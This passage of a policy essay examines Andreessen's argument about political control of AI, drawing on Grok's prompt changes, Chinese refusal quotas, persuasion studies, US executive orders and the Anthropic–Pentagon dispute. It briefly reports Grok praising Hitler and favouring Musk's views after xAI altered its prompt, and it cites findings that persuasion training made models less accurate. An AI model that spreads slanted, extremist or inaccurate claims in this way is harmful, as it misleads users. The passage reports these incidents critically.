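Grok is also the best-documented case of a company changing its chatbot's politics. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee and said the company had removed the instruction. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts.

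In July xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said a faulty update had made Grok liable to echo extremist posts on X for 16 hours. That same week users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a contentious question, and xAI changed the instructions again.

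Brookings, a Washington think tank, tested whether seven chatbots had changed as American politics shifted, and only Grok had moved noticeably. In the Post's 2026 test, Grok still leaned left overall but gave a wholly right-leaning answer on trans rights that matched Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that somebody intervened on that topic, which is plausible, though one answer doesn't prove it.

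These episodes support the part of Andreessen's argument that concerns power. A few people can change what a widely used AI says overnight, and in this case they work for an ally of his in the fight against "woke" AI. The controls are also clumsy, since Grok praised Hitler after xAI told it to be more candid, and years of effort haven't removed the general political lean of AI models. Grok's mistakes came to light quickly because it posts in public. Mistakes in a bank's loan system could take longer to notice because its output isn't public.

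China goes much further by setting the limits in law. Its rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A technical standard from February 2024 adds numerical tests. A company must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and show that the model refuses at least 95% of them. It must keep another 500 that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. The second test prevents companies from avoiding risk by having their models refuse all political questions.

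In the Oversight Board's study, DeepSeek-V3 answered 60 of the Board's opinion questions about China's authorities, and all 60 answers favoured them. The Board used the model through an American cloud service with the provider's safety filters switched off. DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model, but its slant evidently remained when another company hosted it. Andreessen's remedy of open-source AI therefore depends on somebody noticing a bias and having the skill and money to remove it.

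### A thousand times more dangerous?

No study has measured Andreessen's ratio, which compares the danger of political control over AI with that of political control over social media, and it isn't clear what unit such a study would use. Researchers have measured how many people consult AI about public affairs and how much it changes their minds, and both are relevant to the ratio.

Many people use chatbots for news and politics, but chatbots are not yet a dominant source. Hall and his co-authors estimated in 2025 that one in five Americans had asked ChatGPT about politics. In March 2026, a survey by Westwood's laboratory found that nearly half of Americans occasionally use AI for news, though few rely on it to understand politics. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries found that only 7% of respondents used chatbots for news each week. Some people also ask chatbots for voting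 advice, and the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when Danes did so.

In December 2025, Nature published experiments on persuasion by Hause Lin and colleagues, in which chatbots talked with about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for political advertisements. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points.

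In a study published in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring the message to the person. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which lends some support to Andreessen's warning about an AI "programmed to lie".

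In both experiments, the researchers told the chatbots to persuade, and the participants had agreed to have the conversation. An ordinary chatbot with a mild slant would probably be less persuasive. Even taken at face value, the results suggest that AI is a few times as persuasive as an advertisement. That is serious in a close election, but it is far below a thousand times.

A much larger number would have to come from decisions about who gets loans, school places and medical treatment. Thousands of products can use the same model, so a single bad rule could spread further than any platform's moderation policy. As with the gun-shop owner's loan, the effect would depend on how much of each decision the institution leaves to the AI. Surveys of news habits don't measure that.

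## How the argument entered American AI policy

### The meetings of May 2024

Andreessen traces much of his support for Trump to a May 2024 trip to Washington, where he and Horowitz discussed AI with "very senior people in the White House". He described the meetings to Ross Douthat of The New York Times in a January 2025 interview, which Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* quotes at length. He said the officials told them there would be only two or three large AI companies, which the government would directly regulate and control, and no start-ups. The two men asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, since it is only maths and code on the internet. By Andreessen's account, the officials answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to maths or AI if it had to.

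He had already told the story on two podcasts. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* reports that he told Rogan the officials considered the matter "already over". A few weeks later he told Weiss that the meetings were "absolutely horrifying" and that officials had said flatly not to fund AI start-ups, according to Hot Air. The versions agree on the main points, but Andreessen is the source for all of them, and the long speeches he attributes to the officials can hardly be word for word.

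On their firm's podcast in July 2024, the partners had said that the officials they met included Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff; Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the list, but the list doesn't identify who made the remarks. Weiss later put the claim to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said he didn't think it was true. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* reports his saying that he had been in a room with the administration and other companies, but "never anything like that" had come up. Altman also called the administration ineffective, so he was unlikely to have been protecting it. But OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three favoured companies, and he was describing his own meetings,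 not Andreessen's.

Biden's published policy was much milder than the plan Andreessen describes. TechCrunch (2024) describes Biden's executive order of October 2023 as containing voluntary commitments, but the order also required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than about a hundred trillion trillion calculations, how they protected it from theft and how it did in safety tests. They didn't need a licence, and few start-ups could have afforded a model that size. Biden also told agencies to promote competition in AI. In July 2024, two months after the trip, the Commerce Department published a study of open-weight models that Biden had requested in the order, and advised against restricting them for the time being.

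Andreessen could still be right about what he heard. Officials sometimes say things in meetings that never become policy, and he says the ones he met were describing plans that would run into a second term, which Biden didn't get. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, said in 2025 that the administration had been laying a foundation for technology that would arrive after it left office. His remark is consistent with either light regulation or plans for stricter rules later.

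Even if Andreessen's memory is perfect, the officials he quotes talk about how many companies there will be and who will control them. Andreessen himself adds that the purpose was to stop hate speech and misinformation. The story is therefore better evidence of a plan to concentrate the industry than to censor it.

### From a podcast clip to a speech in Paris

In December 2024, David Sacks shared a clip of the Weiss interview with the words "Make Orwell Fiction Again", as MRC Free Speech America reported. Trump had just chosen Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency.

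Later that month the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. The staff pointed to federal grants for tools that detect misinformation and to White House pressure on developers to reduce bias. They recommended that the government stay out of private companies' decisions about misinformation and bias in AI and stop funding research on content moderation.

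Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed a new one calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Vice President JD Vance then made the case abroad at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He promised that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship, and he brought up the black George Washington. He also said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether they would benefit the public or the incumbent. Andreessen had made the same point with his story of Baptists and bootleggers.

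It is hard to tell whether Vance got any of this from Andreessen, since Musk and many others had also complained about Gemini. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 has clearer personal links to Andreessen. Sacks produced it with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former investor at Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). The plan encourages open-weight models, which is the remedy Andreessen proposes. It also directs the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risks.

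Sacks set out his own version of the argument in October 2025, as a guest on a16z's podcast. He said he worried less about a Terminator than about "Orwellian AI", meaning systems that lie to people and rewrite history to suit whoever is in power. This closely resembles Andreessen's warning about an AI "programmed to lie".

### What the orders require

Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. Under the order, federal agencies may buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it meets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that the model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

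A company that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for taking the system out of service. A company can meet the neutrality principle partly through openness, for example by disclosing its system prompt. Because the rule includes the word "intentionally," a slant that a model picked up from its training text, as many seem to have done, would apparently not break it.

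The White House budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts, and into existing ones where practicable. A vendor must supply at least its acceptable use rules, a summary of how the model works and what its limits are, guidance for users, and a way for them to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures.

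On the same day, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. AI companies stand to gain from it. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous, especially any that would make models alter truthful answers. States with laws on the list can lose some federal broadband money. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the task force has to win in court or Congress has to act.

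One of the laws that Trump criticised in the order was Colorado's 2024 act on "algorithmic discrimination". Sacks had argued that developers could comply only by building diversity policies into their models. But the act, as passed, also gave people rights when an AI system helped to turn them down for a job, home or loan. They could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. Banks already under equivalent supervision were exempt, so the gun-shop owner might not have benefited. Still, someone in her position would want these protections if AI becomes a control layer. The federal government could oppose the discrimination rules and leave the right of appeal in place, but the order doesn't distinguish between them.

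### Is this government pressure on speech?

When the federal government refuses to buy AI because of its ideology, it puts pressure on what AI says. In August 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to the "woke AI" order, arguing in part that changes companies make to win government contracts tend to reach ordinary users too. Maintaining a separate model for the government costs money. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of a harmful ideology and gives no example from the right, so a cautious company can infer that left-leaning answers are more likely to lose it a contract.

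Trump answered the objection in the order itself, writing that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The distinction between regulating and buying is real. A school board that chooses one history textbook hasn't banned the others, and a tax office is entitled to a chatbot that doesn't lecture people. American courts also recognise the distinction, within limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could decide which AIDS programmes to fund, but could not make the groups it funded adopt its view on prostitution as their own.

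I find the reply convincing for a tax office's chatbot, as long as companies remain free to sell a different model to everyone else. It is less reassuring if Andreessen's forecast is right, because the order covers the AI people would use to deal with the federal government. A veteran might ask a federal hospital's system about treatment for depression after changing sex, and she would have no competing government to turn to. Officials have to decide which medical statements on that subject are accurate and which are ideological, and the next administration could reverse their decision without amending the order.

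The order also fits badly with the House staff's advice that the government should stay out of companies' decisions about bias. Neutrality is a more attractive goal than most, and models can be more neutral than they usually are. But an official who enforces neutrality has to decide where the middle is, so Andreessen's question, "Whose human values?", applies to that official as much as to a company's staff.

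### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the administration went well beyond choosing what to buy. The military was already using Anthropic's Claude in classified work, and the company would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. In a 27 February post, reprinted in MRC Free Speech America (2026), Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for suppliers that a hostile power might use for sabotage.

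Two days after Trump's order, Sacks replied "True" to the clip about the Biden meetings from the old interview with Weiss, and added that the Biden staff who worked on AI had gone to Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America said his post drew nearly 60 million views. In April the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior Biden adviser, had hired staff with ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and that those staff later pushed for policies Anthropic supported. The report is a fair reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but it doesn't confirm Andreessen's account, because Matheny left the White House in June 2022, nearly two years before the meetings.

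On 3 March Andreessen posted that "every single person who was in favor of government control of AI" was now against it. Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI risk and had spent years calling for more oversight of AI, addressed this charge of hypocrisy and opposed what he called an attempt at "corporate murder".

The post makes a fair debating point, but someone can want a law that makes every AI company test its models for dangerous abilities and still object when officials try to ruin one company for refusing a contract term. The charge of switching sides also applies in the other direction. In 2024 Andreessen was horrified that officials might tell AI companies what to do, and Sacks agreed. Sacks repeated that warning in 2026 while his own administration was punishing a company for refusing its demands.

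The dispute is a good test of Andreessen's argument because both sides could have used it. Trump's supporters could say that a small group of unelected people in San Francisco was deciding what the American military may do, while Anthropic's supporters could say that the government was seizing control of an AI system's limits. Andreessen's fourth step, that a narrow group sets the limits, seems to favour Trump's side, but a president and a defence secretary, who command the military, are also a narrow group.

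Ben Thompson of Stratechery argued that companies building powerful AI will inevitably come under pressure from governments, which have "guns", according to the summary of The a16z Show's *Ben Thompson* (2026). He was speaking on TBPN, a technology talk show, and a16z later released the conversation on its own podcast. He may well be right about what governments will do, but that doesn't establish which limits they ought to override.

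Opinion did not divide neatly by party. In *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, Ezra Klein said that Dean Ball, who drafted most of the AI Action Plan as an adviser in Trump's White House, was "furious" at the treatment of Anthropic. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Ball and the economist Russ Roberts discussed whether a private company may insist on such red lines in matters of national security.

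I think the government's position was strong up to a point. A military has good reason not to depend on a supplier that can veto its operations, and the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract and bought from a competitor. Andreessen's own remedy, competition among AI companies, would have worked well here, and Anthropic would have kept its terms. The supply-chain label went further because it threatened Anthropic's business with other customers. The defence that the government is only choosing what it buys doesn't cover that.

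Relations later improved somewhat. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei in April, while the government was still fighting the company in court, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

OpenAI took a more cooperative route. In July 2026, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with the administration before going ahead with a release, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). By September, the administration was also reviewing OpenAI's Astra model, the first to reach the company's "critical" level for cyber abilities. Altman called that review productive (Axios, 2026, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*).

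The Astra review was voluntary and nobody was banning start-ups, so this wasn't the plan Andreessen attributes to Biden's officials. But a few large companies were now working closely with the government on models before release. The public couldn't see what the government had asked for, so it couldn't have told a request to block help with hacking from a request to soften an answer about the president.

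The summary of Andreessen's May 2026 conversation with Rogan lists censorship and centralised power among the subjects but doesn't mention a control layer, so it is not evidence that he repeated the claim.

### Andreessen's interests

Andreessen's firm has invested in AI companies including Musk's xAI, the French developer Mistral and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. In August 2023 it also gave grants to people working on open-source AI, including Eric Hartford, for "uncensored" models, which are retrained to refuse less. The firm could expect no direct profit from the grants, but free models help the start-ups it backs. Andreessen was also a small early investor in The Free Press, which published the Weiss interview and disclosed the connection.

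White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress now regularly call Andreessen's firm first when they consider a move on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, cites Bloomberg's reporting that the firm helped shape the order against state laws. A month before Trump signed it, Andreessen wrote that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer".

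The firm is also a main funder of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes much AI regulation. One of its targets was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety act and ran for Congress. He faced more than $2.5 million in opposition spending, according to a summary of The Ezra Klein Show.

These interests matter most where we have to rely on Andreessen's word. He is a party to the story of the Biden meetings and has gained from it politically, so it is reasonable to want a second witness who wasn't his business partner. His interests matter much less to the argument about the control layer. Whether banks will hand loan decisions to AI, or whether chatbots refuse to write lawful protest flyers, doesn't depend on what he owns, so those claims still have to be judged on the evidence.

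His opponents also have interests. Anthropic sells AI and could gain from rules that a smaller company would struggle to meet, and Sacks accuses it of wanting that advantage.

### Amodei's plan and "regulatory capture"

Sacks first made that accusation in October 2025, against Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. He wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). Amodei answered within days in a long post, saying that Anthropic agreed with the administration on key parts of AI policy and had publicly praised some of its orders (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official*, 2025). Sacks denied that he was targeting the company, citing the White House's recent approval of Claude for government use (Fortune,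 2025). Four months later, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

In November 2026 Amodei went further and outlined a law for the most advanced AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, allow outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

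Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest companies, gets the government to write or apply rules for the industry's benefit, often by hindering rivals. Censorship means suppressing what people say or read. A costly licence for training AI could protect Anthropic from competitors without restricting what models can say about the president. A law against insulting the president could apply equally to every company and give none of them an advantage.

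Sacks's charge depends on whom Amodei's rules would burden and whom they would keep out of the market. The plan is for the most advanced companies, so it should have little effect on a start-up that builds a tutoring service on another company's model. A start-up that wants to train a rival to Claude would eventually face the same tests and delays as Anthropic, with less money to pay for them. But the waiting period would apply first to the leaders, including Anthropic, and slow them down while others catch up. It would be odd for a company seeking a monopoly to ask for this, but that doesn't disprove the charge, since the leaders may think they can withstand the delay.

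Andreessen argues that capture makes censorship easier. But the plan's measures, as Amodei outlined them, don't deal with political opinions or offensive language. The power to block training is the most concerning part for someone worried about censorship, because an official who can stop a company's next model could use that power to pressure the company for a favour. Congress could make that harder by listing the dangers that justify a block and letting the company appeal to a court.
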